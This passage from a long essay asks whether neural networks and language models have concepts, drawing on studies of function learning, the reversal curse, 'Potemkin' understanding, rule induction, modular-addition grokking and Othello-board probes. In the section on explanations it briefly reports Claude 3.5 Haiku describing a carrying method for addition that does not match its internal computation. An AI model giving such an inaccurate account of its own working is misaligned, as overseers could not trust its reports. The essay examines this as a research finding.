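GPT-3.5 could define most of the simple functions. It defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time, but showed no sign that it could define x + 5. It often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead, so it may have learned only that the function adds a small number. In a separate run, however, it could define x + 883. It struggled with functions that involve two operations, such as 3x + 2. It could also find inputs from outputs, but combining functions was harder. It beat the baseline by 20% when adding or subtracting two functions' outputs, and by only 6% when applying one function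 to the output of another.

A lookup table couldn't have given a definition, so the model did more than store the pairs. But GPT-3.5 could already add and divide, and the training only had to connect a new name with a function that the model could already describe. The experiment doesn't test whether a model can form the concept of addition from pairs of numbers.

Another of their tasks shows how much the model relied on its earlier training. The researchers trained it on the distances from a city labelled only "City 50337" to known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. The hidden city was Paris, and they repeated the task with four other cities. The model named the right city 56% of the time on average. It could also pick out a typical local food, although the training data gave only distances. But when the hidden city was Ankara, the models tended to answer Istanbul, even after training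 on distances to other places in Turkey. The researchers attributed this to a bias towards well-known cities.

Treutlein and colleagues call the ability unreliable because the results varied between training runs and with the wording of the questions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the other four tasks, but the researchers didn't train it on the functions because of the cost. They used OpenAI's training service, so they couldn't examine the model or its earlier training data. Each function also had a name, which may have given the model something to link what it learned to. Without names, the models did better than the baseline at identifying the functions, but still poorly.

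### Reading a mapping backwards

Inverting a function isn't always evidence of a rule. Anyone can use LOOK-UP's table backwards by finding a distance and reading off the time beside it. The test is more informative for language models, because they are surprisingly bad at reversing what they have memorised.

A language model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't complete "B is" with A. Lukas Berglund and colleagues named this problem the reversal curse in 2023. In their tests, GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time.

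The reversal curse may not have affected the functions because they aren't arbitrary facts. If a function subtracts 1 and the output is −76, the input must be −75, and GPT-3.5 could already do that arithmetic. By contrast, nobody could work out from the name of Tom Cruise's mother who her son is. Failing to reverse an arbitrary fact may therefore reflect only poor recall, but a learner that can't undo a subtraction hasn't fully understood subtraction.

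In *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) argue that the original test of the reversal curse was unclear. "Is" doesn't always express a relation that holds in both directions, since a poodle is a dog but a dog needn't be a poodle. A model might also fail to produce A when given B but still judge "B is A" to be true.

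They therefore asked two small models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, yes-or-no questions about invented symbols. They trained only the lists of numbers that represented the new symbols and left the rest of each model unchanged, so any ability to reason logically had to be in the model already. When the training contained only the facts needed to infer the answers, such as a < b and b < c, both models averaged 45% correct, which the researchers considered inconclusive. Some of these training sets contained only true statements, so a model could have learned to say yes to everything. With more varied examples, Llama averaged 65% and Mistral 60%, compared with 49% for a program that only matched the proportion of yes and no answers in training. Llama then did reliably better than chance on most of the inferences, including the one from a = b to b = a. The reversal curse is therefore partly a result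 of how researchers train and question a model, although 65% is far from mastery of such simple relations.

### Definitions without application

A learner can also state a relationship correctly and then fail to use it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the haiku and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to classify examples, produce their own, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept.

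In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then completed a poem by pairing "out" with "soft". When asked whether those words rhyme, it answered that they don't.

| Task, after a correct definition | Reported failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples | 0.55 | about 27.5% |
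| Producing an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The first rate is double the share of wrong answers. Someone who guesses between yes and no is wrong half the time, so doubling makes 1 stand for chance. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled only this rate, so producing and editing did go wrong two times in five. A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, complains that the doubling inflates the results, but it mistakenly halves all three rates.

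They use these results to question whether exams written for people can test programs. An exam covers very few of the possible questions about a concept. It works because people misunderstand things in only a few ways, and each way leads to a predictable pattern of mistakes. Suppose that people only ever make two mistakes about haiku, whose lines have 5, 7 and 5 syllables. Some think the pattern is 5-8-5, and others accept any three lines that total 17. Two questions are then enough:

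- Is a 5-7-5 poem a haiku? People who believe in 5-8-5 wrongly say no.
- Is a 6-6-5 poem a haiku? People who only count to 17 wrongly say yes.

A person who answers both questions correctly must have the correct rule, because no other human interpretation fits those answers. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set of questions a keystone. But a program might follow the correct rule except in poems about frogs. It would answer both questions correctly, and nobody would think to test it for that exception. This is the problem of plus and quus again, with the added claim that exams are reliable for people because people don't follow rules like quus.

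The LessWrong post objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, so a definition isn't a keystone for people either. This is a fair criticism of the experiment but not of the general argument, which needs only some set of questions that can show whether a person understands the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues also tried longer sets, which required models to classify examples correctly as well as give the definition. Models that passed these did only modestly better on later questions. The standard was strict, since a model had to get all ten later questions right, and a learner with a 93% chance of answering each one correctly would do that only about half the time.

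The more serious weakness is that nobody gave the same tasks to people. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes they think no competent person would make, and "soft" for "out" is certainly one. Other tasks had less clear answers. For the psychological biases, models classified posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and experts decided the correct answers. People who can define the sunk cost fallacy might well disagree about some of those posts. The LessWrong critic disputes much of the paper but still doubts that people would fail as often as the models did.

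Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, accept the failures but reject the comparison with a Potemkin village, which is all façade. GPT-4o could explain the rhyme scheme and also recognise its own mistake, so it had more than the definition. They argue that language models contain many mechanisms working in parallel, and that the mechanism for explaining a concept may be largely separate from the one for using it. A useful mechanism could be inactive, or other mechanisms could outweigh it. In one experiment they cite, models that had failed to balance brackets balanced them nearly perfectly once researchers strengthened their more reliable mechanisms. A failure to apply a definition is therefore weak evidence that a model has only the definition, though it is still good evidence about what the model will do when someone relies on it.

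All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, and their failure rates don't apply to current models. The paper's results already show a sign of change. When the researchers asked models to produce an example and later asked whether it was one, GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, while o3-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason before answering, did so less than 2% of the time.

Newer models can still get definitions wrong, but sometimes for a different reason. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models can detect incomplete definitions. One definition of a standby component left out that it takes over when the main component fails. GPT-5.2 supplied this condition in its reasoning and then accepted the definition as correct. It failed the test, but a learner with no idea what a standby component was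 could hardly have supplied the missing condition.

### Finding a rule and acting on it

A model may have read hundreds of definitions of a haiku, but it has to find an invented rule before it can state or use it. Finding the rule is a separate difficulty from applying it. In *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026), 16 models had to learn an invented visual category from one example that belonged to it and a few that didn't. When given the rule, all but one scored at least 0.98 at applying it. When they had to find it themselves, ten scored between 0.46 and 0.69, even with accurate written descriptions in place of the pictures.

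*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) separates three steps: inducing a physical law, formulating it and organising the result. Claude Opus 4.7 passed three of its five trials, GPT-5.5 two and Gemini 3.1 Pro one. Five trials each are too few to rank the models. The more interesting result is that they tended to fail at different steps. Gemini usually failed at inducing the law, a step Claude always passed.

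A model may also get a single answer right without having found the rule. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, showed models three pairs of coloured grids and asked them to apply the same transformation to ten more. The best model got 63% of the new grids right on average, but no model got all ten right on more than 24% of the tasks. If a model had an independent 63% chance of getting each grid right, it would get all ten right only about 1% of the time. The correct answers therefore cluster by task, as they would if the model found the full rule for some tasks and only part of it, or none, for others. One way to check is to ask for the rule along with the grid and have people judge whether it is the intended one, as *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) did.

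Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) had models infer hidden rules and act on them in a text game called Hero's Journey. The player has to defeat a guardian with the right weapon, which depends on the guardian's class and role. For example, rangers might require a colossal weapon and berserkers a grey one, so a guardian who is both can be beaten only with a colossal grey weapon. Accounts of earlier fights contain enough information to work out the rule. In other versions, the hidden rule determines which steps to take and in what order.

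The researchers scored each player's statement of the rule from 0 to 2. They also scored how efficiently the player won, because someone who tries every weapon will win eventually without any rule. If trying everything would take n attempts and the player succeeds on attempt t, the efficiency is

(n/t − 1) / (n − 1).

With n = 9, a player who wins on the first attempt scores 1, one who wins on the third scores 0.25, and one who needs all nine attempts scores 0. The researchers multiplied this score by the player's success rate.

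The two scores had a correlation of 0.54 across six models and eight tasks. For people it was 0.85, but only seven were tested. The correlation doesn't prove that the models acted on the rules they stated, because a better model would tend to do better at both, and so would any model on an easier task. An experiment in which the researchers removed some of the accounts gives better evidence. On most tasks, the two models they tested did worse when the remaining accounts no longer determined the rule, and did no better when they got twice as many accounts as they needed.

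The connection was weaker in both directions for the models than for people. For rules about steps, the models' correlation was only 0.36. Some models, particularly Gemini 3.1 Flash, did fairly well but hardly ever stated the right rule. On one task, the models' success rose and fell with the chance of winning by copying a weapon from the accounts, which suggests that they were copying. GPT-5.4-mini did better when it only had to name the answer than when it had to play the game, by 0.10 for rules about weapons and 0.27 for rules about steps. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, since only the game penalised extra attempts.

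### Explanations that don't match the computation

A model that states a correct rule and gets the right answer may not have used that rule. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. As Queloz and Beckmann describe it, one pathway estimates that the answer is around 92, while another uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ends in 5. The closest number that fits is 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

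The model's explanation correctly describes how to add but misdescribes what the network did. This mismatch doesn't show that the model lacks the concept of addition, because that concept is about the target, and someone can have it without knowing anything about their own brain. But it does mean that the explanation can't be used as evidence of how the model gets its answers, or of whether it will get the next one right.

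The same ambiguity affected another of Treutlein and colleagues' tasks. They trained models on the results of single coin flips, where one coin landed heads 80% of the time. The models predicted heads for that coin more than 90% of the time, so an answer of "80%" would be right about the coin but wrong about the model's own predictions. Rescoring the answers against the models' own predictions lowered GPT-3.5's results and raised GPT-4's, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the answers described the coin or the models' predictions.

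People's explanations can be wrong too. In a study Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. When asked why, they cited quality, and nobody mentioned position. We don't conclude from their mistaken explanations that they had no concept of stockings.

Training can improve a model's account of itself. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B to describe what triggers particular patterns of activity inside the original. Another language model scored the descriptions against reference descriptions, giving the trained copies about 76 out of 100 and an untrained copy 40. A model from a different family scored 70 after the same training, so it seems to help if the explainer resembles the network it explains.

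A description can identify an internal state without being true of it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes this point about a method that turns a network's activity into English, then checks whether a second network can reconstruct the activity from the text. Success shows that the text has enough information to identify the right activity, much as a red sticker can identify a box without describing its contents. Trained explanations therefore need a separate check against what the network does.

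### Rules that people follow but can't state

People often apply rules they can't put into words. Most English speakers would say "a big red ball" and not "a red big ball", but few could state the rule for ordering adjectives. The psychologist Arthur Reber studied this in the laboratory from the 1960s, using artificial grammars. In a simple grammar, a string might start with T, continue with any number of S's, and end with XV. This allows TXV and TSSXV but not TVX.

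Reber's participants memorised strings of letters without being told that a grammar had generated them. He then told them that the strings followed rules and asked them to judge whether new strings followed them too. People in such experiments are typically right 60% to 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, yet they can say little about the rules. Reber called this implicit learning and took it to show that participants had unconsciously learned the grammar's abstract structure.

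Later researchers doubted that participants had learned the grammar. Pierre Perruchet and Chantal Pacteau found that people who had studied only pairs of letters could judge new strings nearly as well as people who had studied whole strings. Someone who remembers that TS and XV are common, and that VX never occurs, can judge strings quite well without knowing the rules. Don Dulany and colleagues asked participants to mark the part of each string that made it right or wrong, and the marks accounted for most of their judgements. On this view, participants could report what they had learned, but it wasn't the rule the experimenter had in mind.

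Some evidence also supports Reber. People with amnesia sort new strings about as well as anyone else, even though they are worse at recognising the strings they studied, so the sorting can't depend entirely on conscious memory of examples. But the dispute is a warning for anyone judging programs, because a learner that can't state the rule may have learned a different rule that gives the same answers most of the time, rather than just lacking words for the right one.

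When a learner hasn't stated a relationship, someone else may be able to state it. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), language models tried to put experts' unspoken knowledge into words from what the experts did, then used it to answer questions. This improved the answers with strong models but not with a weak one. In the main analysis, GPT-4o both wrote and graded the answers, but the main findings held when another company's model, xAI's Grok 4 Fast, graded them. If the method works as described, the experts had knowledge that could be stated, even though they hadn't stated it.

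### Whether a concept requires a statement

It would be odd to say that a learner has a concept only if it can state it. Infants who give a toy fish a drink can't state anything, and most adults couldn't define a chair well enough to exclude every stool. This requirement would also make concepts depend on language, which would rule out animals without testing them.

The opposing argument is that people can do things with a rule they can state that they can't do with one they can't state. Someone who can say that a haiku has 5-7-5 syllables can teach the rule, question it and work out whether a haiku could have 18 syllables. Reber's participants could only judge whether a string seemed right. That is a serious gap for Brandom, who requires a concept user to have some grasp of what follows from a classification. He doesn't require a definition, however. By his standard, a person who knows that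 arthritis hurts and that doctors treat it, but can't define it, does better than someone who can only repeat the dictionary entry.

Being able to state the relationship isn't sufficient either, unless having a concept takes very little. A social externalist could say that anyone who uses the word "haiku", and accepts correction from people who know more, can think about haiku, but we wouldn't ask that person to judge a haiku competition. The results of Mancoridis and colleagues suggest we should be similarly cautious about a program's definitions.

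A learner's statement of a rule is most useful for judging whether they have the concept when it is used to predict what they will do. A person who says that haiku have 5-8-5 syllables should write 5-8-5 poems, reject real haiku and correct other people's to 5-8-5. If she does, she has a mistaken concept, but it governs what she does. If a program gives the right definition but its mistakes follow no pattern that the definition would explain, its ability to define the word is separate from its ability to use it.

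The judge can also change the rule, for example by telling the learner that in a certain competition the middle line must have eight syllables. A learner whose stated rule guides its behaviour should then write, classify and correct poems by the new rule without seeing any new examples. One that merely repeats the new rule will go on accepting 5-7-5 poems.

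## Looking inside the learner for a representation of the target

A learner may follow a rule that it can't state, or that differs from the one it states. If the learner is a program, researchers can record the internal activity that leads to an answer, change any part of that activity and run the program again. They can therefore look for a representation of the target inside the program.

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) sets two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must be active when the network receives an instance of the concept, and removing or altering it must change the predictions that depend on the concept. For example, a part that represented addition would be active whenever the network added, and removing it would leave the network unable to add.

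Suppose one unit in the cat-flap program is active for nearly every photograph of a cat. It meets the first condition, but the rest of the network might not use it. If the program stops recognising cats when researchers switch the unit off, it meets the second condition too. The unit could still be a fur detector, since the program may need fur to recognise cats. Neither condition strictly requires the unit to be inactive for dogs and fur coats, so a judge should check that as well.

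Often no single unit passes the test. Räz mentions units that respond to seemingly unrelated things, such as cats and cars, and Freiesleben thinks the evidence that single units represent human concepts is very weak. Many researchers look instead for directions. A direction is a particular combination of activity across many units, much as a chord is a combination of notes.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes an example from Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model from 2024. Researchers found a direction that was active for descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it, and that reached its highest levels only for that bridge. When they held the direction at ten times its normal maximum, the model's replies kept returning to the bridge, and a question about its physical form produced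 the answer "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". This shows that the direction can affect what the model writes. But ten times the maximum is far outside normal operation, so the experiment is weaker evidence about what the direction does in an ordinary conversation.

### What a probe fits

If researchers already have a concept in mind, they can search for it with a probe. A linear probe multiplies the activity of each unit by a weight, adds the results and adds a constant. For a network with only two units, it might be

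score = 2 × (activity of unit 1) − 1 × (activity of unit 2) − 1,

with any score above zero counting as "cat". Activities of 1.5 and 0.5 give 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, so the probe's answer is "cat". Researchers find the weights by running the network on labelled photographs and adjusting the probe, but not the network, until the scores match the labels. They then try the probe on new photographs.

A probe can fit well for the wrong reason. If all the photographs without cats show empty rooms, the probe may have found a direction for animals. The input may also give the answer away, so that anyone could predict it without the network's help. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes measuring a probe's score against two reference points:

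share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score that a simple predictor gets from a stated part of the input, and the ceiling is the best score that the whole input allows. Earlier researchers had used probes to read the coordinates of named places from the activity of Llama-2, a language model from Meta. Garg predicted the same coordinates from short runs of letters in the names and got an R² of 0.61 for places around the world. The published probes recovered 63% to 77% of the gap between that floor and the ceiling, so the model had added a good deal to what the letters provide. For places within New York City, the letters alone scored 0.33. The probes scored 0.22 for a small version of the model and 0.36 for a large one, which is no evidence that the model had a map of the city.

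A probe that scores above the baseline can't show that the network uses the information the probe reads. For example, the vision-language models that wrongly answered that a puma had four legs had the right number available in their image-processing component. To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers have to intervene by altering its activity and observing the output.

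Interventions can also mislead. Switching off almost any active part of a network makes its answers worse, so a loss of accuracy is weak evidence that the part represents the target. It is better evidence if altering the information in that part changes the answers in the specific way the alteration implies. And if two parts do the same job, switching off only one may change nothing.

### Addition on a clock

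Researchers have worked out one small mechanism in unusual detail. On a 12-hour dial, 7 + 8 = 3, because eight hours after seven o'clock is three o'clock. This is addition modulo 12, which means adding the numbers, dividing by 12 and keeping the remainder.

You can do the same sum with rotations. Each hour is 30°, measured clockwise from the top of the dial, so 7 is 210° and 8 is 240°. Together they make 450°, which is one full turn plus 90°, or 3 o'clock.

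A network can't turn a hand, but it can do the same thing with coordinates. The cosine of an angle gives a point's height above the centre of the dial, and the sine gives its distance to the right. For 7, these are −0.87 and −0.5. For 8, they are −0.5 and −0.87. The usual formulas for adding angles then need only multiplication and addition:

cos(210° + 240°) = (−0.87 × −0.5) − (−0.5 × −0.87) = 0

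sin(210° + 240°) = (−0.5 × −0.5) + (−0.87 × −0.87) = 1

The point level with the centre and one unit to the right is 3 o'clock.

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found this procedure in a small transformer that they had trained on examples of addition modulo 113, such as 55 + 71 = 13, without giving it the rule. Beckmann and Queloz explain that the network places each number on a circle, combines two positions with the formulas above, and scores every possible answer by the cosine of its angular distance from the result.

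One circle isn't precise enough. On a dial with 113 numbers, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998. The network therefore uses five circles, on which the numbers are spaced differently, and adds up the scores. The 12-hour dial shows why this helps. Suppose that on a second circle each hour is 150° instead of 30°. The scores for 7 + 8 are then:

| Possible answer | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
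|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First circle | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Second circle | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Total | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

On the first circle, 4 scores almost as high as 3. On the second, 4 is almost opposite 3, so it is eliminated, and the best remaining wrong answer has half the score of the right one.

### From memorising to generalising

The network didn't start with this procedure. It soon got all its training examples right but did badly on sums it hadn't seen. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose sharply to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call "grokking".

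Freeborn repeated the experiment with a similar network, training it on 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and saw the same jump. He then broke the network's table of scores down into waves. A few frequencies accounted for most of the table, as they should if the scores depend on positions on a few circles, whereas a table of memorised answers would need many frequencies.

The jump depends on weight decay, a penalty on large weights that works against storing every sum separately. At different stages of training, Nanda and colleagues switched off the circles to measure how much the network had memorised, and switched off everything else to measure how well the circles worked alone. The circles had developed gradually while the score on new sums was still poor. The score jumped only later, as weight decay removed the memorised answers that had been interfering.

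For much of the training, a judge who relied on test scores would therefore have concluded that the network had only memorised. In this case, looking inside the network gave an earlier and more accurate answer.

### Two procedures with the same outputs

Also in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that some networks get the same answers by a different procedure. They called the rotation procedure the clock and the new one the pizza. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) explains that a clock network has to multiply the coordinates of the two numbers, while a pizza network only adds them.

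Adding the coordinates of 7 and 8 gives a point in the direction of 225°, halfway between 210° and 240°. Doubling 225° gives 450°, which is 3 o'clock again. The numbers 1 and 2, which also add up to 3, give a point at 45°, directly opposite the first. Every pair that adds up to 3 on the dial gives a point on this line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, and the lines cut the dial into slices.

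Unlike a clock network, a pizza network computes some sums with less confidence than others. The numbers 4 and 11 also add up to 3, but they are far apart on the dial, so their coordinates nearly cancel. The resulting point is on the right line but only about a quarter as far from the centre as the point for 7 and 8. Another circle can make up for this if the two numbers are closer together on it. Zhong and colleagues used this dependence on the distance between the numbers to tell the two kinds of network apart.

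*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the networks, which appear to use different rules for addition, both carry out the same algorithm at a more abstract level, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem implies that each hour on a 12-hour dial is determined by its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. For instance, 3 is the only hour that leaves remainders of 0 and 3. In a pizza network trained on addition modulo 59, a neuron that responded strongly to one number also responded strongly to numbers about four places away. Each group of such neurons narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced candidates, and only one candidate fits all the groups.

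So whether two learners use the same procedure depends on the level of description, as it did with Kepler's laws and Newton's. This matters in practice because a researcher who knew only about the clock algorithm could search a network that uses the pizza algorithm, find no rotations and wrongly conclude that the network had memorised its answers.

### The board inside an Othello network

The most disputed case is a network that plays Othello. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves shows which squares are occupied, but who holds each one has to be worked out.

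In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves, such as "E3, D3, C5", without showing it a board or telling it the rules. It almost always predicted legal moves. It still did so when they trained it without any of the games that began with a certain opening move, which make up about a quarter of all possible games.

They then tried to read the board from the network's activity. Linear probes did badly, but a more powerful probe, itself a small network, got fewer than 2% of the squares wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that such a probe might have computed the board itself instead of reading it from the network. The same kind of probe failed on a network with random weights, which is some evidence against this. But a random network may also scramble the list of moves that the probe would need to compute the board.

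Nanda and colleagues gave a better answer by training linear probes to sort squares into "mine", "yours" and "empty" from the point of view of the player to move, instead of "black", "white" and "empty". These probes were almost perfectly accurate. This coding makes sense for a network that has to predict both players' moves, because the same rule then works for both.

Garg has since compared these results with a baseline that predicted each square from who had placed the disc there, ignoring all changes of colour. This baseline got 80% of squares right. The linear probe for black and white got only 74%, so its score was no evidence that the network represents the board. The probe for "mine" and "yours" got 99%, against a baseline of 81%, so the network must keep track of the changes of colour.

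The network also uses this representation of the board. Li and colleagues altered the network's activity so that the probe classified one disc as the other colour, and the network switched to moves that were legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, which the network can't have memorised from its training. The representation therefore meets both of Freiesleben's conditions.

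Later work has mostly supported this. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models of various designs on the game and found that they had all learned the layout of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the network's mechanism as updating its representation of the board, then using it to work out the legal moves.

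Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, asked whether the network also represents the rules. The probability it gave to illegal moves rose during the game but never exceeded 7.1%. Linear probes could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, and moves onto an occupied square, moves that trap nothing and moves out of turn from one another. Cao and colleagues didn't alter the network's activity to see whether its predictions changed, so for the rules they have evidence only of the first condition.

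### Why new questions don't always reach the board

The inductive bias probe, which retrains a network on invented labels and compares its answers, gave a less favourable result. Vafa and colleagues ran it on untrained networks and on networks trained on 20 million Othello games. Two sequences of moves count as the same state if they lead to the same board. A perfect score is again 1.

| Type of network | Same answer for equal boards: untrained | Trained | Different answers for different boards: untrained | Trained |
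|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

Others had found a representation of the board in transformers, yet training made no measurable difference to how often this transformer treated equal boards alike. The comparison is a little harsh, since the untrained transformer did unusually well and the trained one still had the highest score of the five trained networks. The scores for different boards are more informative, because in all five cases the trained network was worse than the untrained one at distinguishing them.

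Vafa and colleagues explain this by the training, which rewarded predicting legal moves. To do that, a network needs to represent only enough of the board to work out which moves are legal. Suppose a row ends at the edge of the board with an empty square, a white disc, a black disc and one more disc in the corner. Black can play on the empty square whatever colour the corner disc is, because the white disc lies between that square and a black disc. Two boards that differ only in the corner disc's colour have the same legal moves as far as that row is concerned, but they may differ in who is ahead.

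Two results support the explanation. Networks retrained to output the whole board often produced a wrong board that still had exactly the right legal moves. In every type of network tested, the answers for two different boards were more alike if the boards had the same legal moves.

These results are compatible with the board being readable from the network's activity, because altering the activity shows what the network relies on to predict the next move, whereas retraining shows what it relies on to learn something new from a few examples. The activity contains the board, but it may also contain the order of the moves and the list of legal ones. The network could fit a small set of new labels using any of these, and nothing in its original training would lead it to use the board rather than the others.

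The figures are also closer than they look. A probe that classifies 99% of squares correctly would get all 64 right only about 53% of the time if its errors were independent (0.99^64 ≈ 0.53). Many boards could therefore have a wrong disc or two, particularly where the mistake makes no difference to the next move.

Retraining could also have damaged the network's representation of the board, as it seems to have damaged the orbit network's information about force. To check this, researchers could leave the network unchanged and train only a linear readout to answer a new question, such as which player has more discs. If "mine" and "yours" can be read for every square, answering takes little more than adding them up. An accurate readout would mean that the board was available and that retraining the whole network had failed to find it.

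Training data matters too. Cao and colleagues describe earlier work by Vafa's group on a network trained on championship games. The network predicted a move after one opening but rejected it after another opening that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, it produced mostly invalid games. A network trained on random legal games didn't have this problem, presumably because those games included a much greater variety of boards.

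### Tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three tiers of understanding. In conceptual understanding, a network connects the many appearances of one thing, such as the bridge. In state-of-the-world understanding, it connects such things into facts and may update those facts. Their main example is the Othello board. In principled understanding, it replaces a collection of facts with a rule that produces them, as the modular addition network did.

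One of Beckmann and Queloz's arguments about Othello now looks doubtful. Li and colleagues measured how much each square contributed to a network's prediction. For a network trained on random games, only the squares that made the move legal mattered, but for one trained on championship games, many distant squares did. Beckmann and Queloz take this broader pattern as a sign that the network grasps the board as a connected whole. But networks trained on championship games also responded differently to the same board after different openings, so the distant squares may have mattered because they indicated which familiar game was being played.

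Their other main claim, that networks combine mechanisms of very different quality, has held up better. Besides its representation of the board, the Othello network has units that apply only in particular cases, such as a move to A4 when certain neighbouring squares are occupied. Other units track how far the game has progressed and favour edge squares towards the end. Nanda and colleagues also found that the network relied less on its board representation in the last few moves.

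Language models show the same mixture. Researchers found a mechanism in one that responded correctly to the logical form of an argument, but other mechanisms that responded to the plausibility of the statements often outweighed it. In another experiment, researchers removed the weights that mattered for only a few inputs. The model then recited less text and answered fewer questions from memory, but its logical reasoning remained largely intact.

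Finding a good mechanism therefore doesn't prove that a given answer came from it, so the tiers suit mechanisms better than whole learners. The modular addition network reaches the top tier with its one rule, though it can do nothing else and couldn't adapt if the modulus changed from 113 to 114. Beckmann and Queloz partly allow for this by calling such understanding crystallised, as opposed to fluid understanding, which finds new rules when needed.

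### Fractured understanding

Freeborn accepts that both the addition network and the Othello network understand something about their targets. His Fractured Understanding Hypothesis is that networks often achieve such understanding, but that it tends to be fragmented. It works in many cases without resting on a few principles that apply everywhere, and its variables are often not the ones a person would choose, as with the Othello network's "mine" and "yours", a mild example.

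He borrows a test for identifying a patchwork from the philosopher Ioannis Votsis, who calls a theory monstrous if evidence for one part gives no support to the rest. While the addition network was still memorising, a correct answer to 55 + 71 was no reason to trust its answer to 56 + 71. Once it was using the circles, each correct answer was evidence for the procedure that produced all the others.

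Freeborn's explanation is that a network flexible enough to find a general pattern is also flexible enough to fit its examples piece by piece, and training rewards a low error however the network achieves it. This is plausible, and it fits the networks that merged boards with the same legal moves. But the hypothesis is about what usually happens, and four worked examples can't establish that. In two of them, the network even succeeded. The addition network found a general rule, and a network trained on a formula's values at separate points in space, where zero marks the surface of a doughnut, reproduced a surface with exactly one hole.

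The hypothesis is most useful as a guide for a judge, who can check whether correcting one of a network's mistakes also improves its related answers. It should if the network uses one representation for all of them, but not if its knowledge is fractured.

### Whether the learner can use what it represents

A sceptic can accept all of these findings and still deny that the networks have concepts. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a comparison with a climate model that has no variable for jet streams. A classifier could be trained to find jet streams in the model's calculations, but nobody would say that the model understands them. They reply that the network represents the Othello board in a simple, linear form, and that altering this representation changes the network's moves. This is a good reply to the charge that researchers are reading something into the network, but it doesn't show that the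 network can do with the board what someone with the concept of a board can do.

Instead of a concept, a network may have what the philosopher Florian Boge calls a functional concept proxy. As Freiesleben reports, Boge thinks that networks develop these proxies, which play the inferential role of a concept in certain contexts but don't capture its meaning or its relations to other concepts. The addition network fits this description well. Someone who understands the dial can find what to add to 8 to get 3 by turning back from 3. Like the medium-build program, the network contains everything needed for this but can't do it.

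The Othello network comes closer in one respect. Researchers could change one square without disturbing the others, and the network responded sensibly to boards that could never have appeared in its training. Its representation therefore has parts that recombine, which is roughly what the Generality Constraint requires, though here the parts are limited to 64 squares and three possible contents. But the researchers did the recombining, and the network can't set up a board for itself and consider what would follow.

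One could object that this is unfair, because the network has only one way to respond. A person who could only name the next move might seem just as limited, whatever they understood. Retraining is a reasonable answer because it gives the network another way to respond, and the retrained Othello networks made poor use of the board. If a linear readout from the unchanged network did much better, the objection would be much stronger.

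Language models can already answer many kinds of questions, so researchers can test them more directly. They could alter a model's activity so that it represented the Golden Gate Bridge as being in Los Angeles, then ask for directions to the bridge, the local weather and the nearest airport. If all the answers moved to Los Angeles, the model would be using one representation for all of them. If only the directions changed, the model would have separate facts about the bridge, and the researchers would have found one of them.

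## A full assessment: a model that predicts human choices

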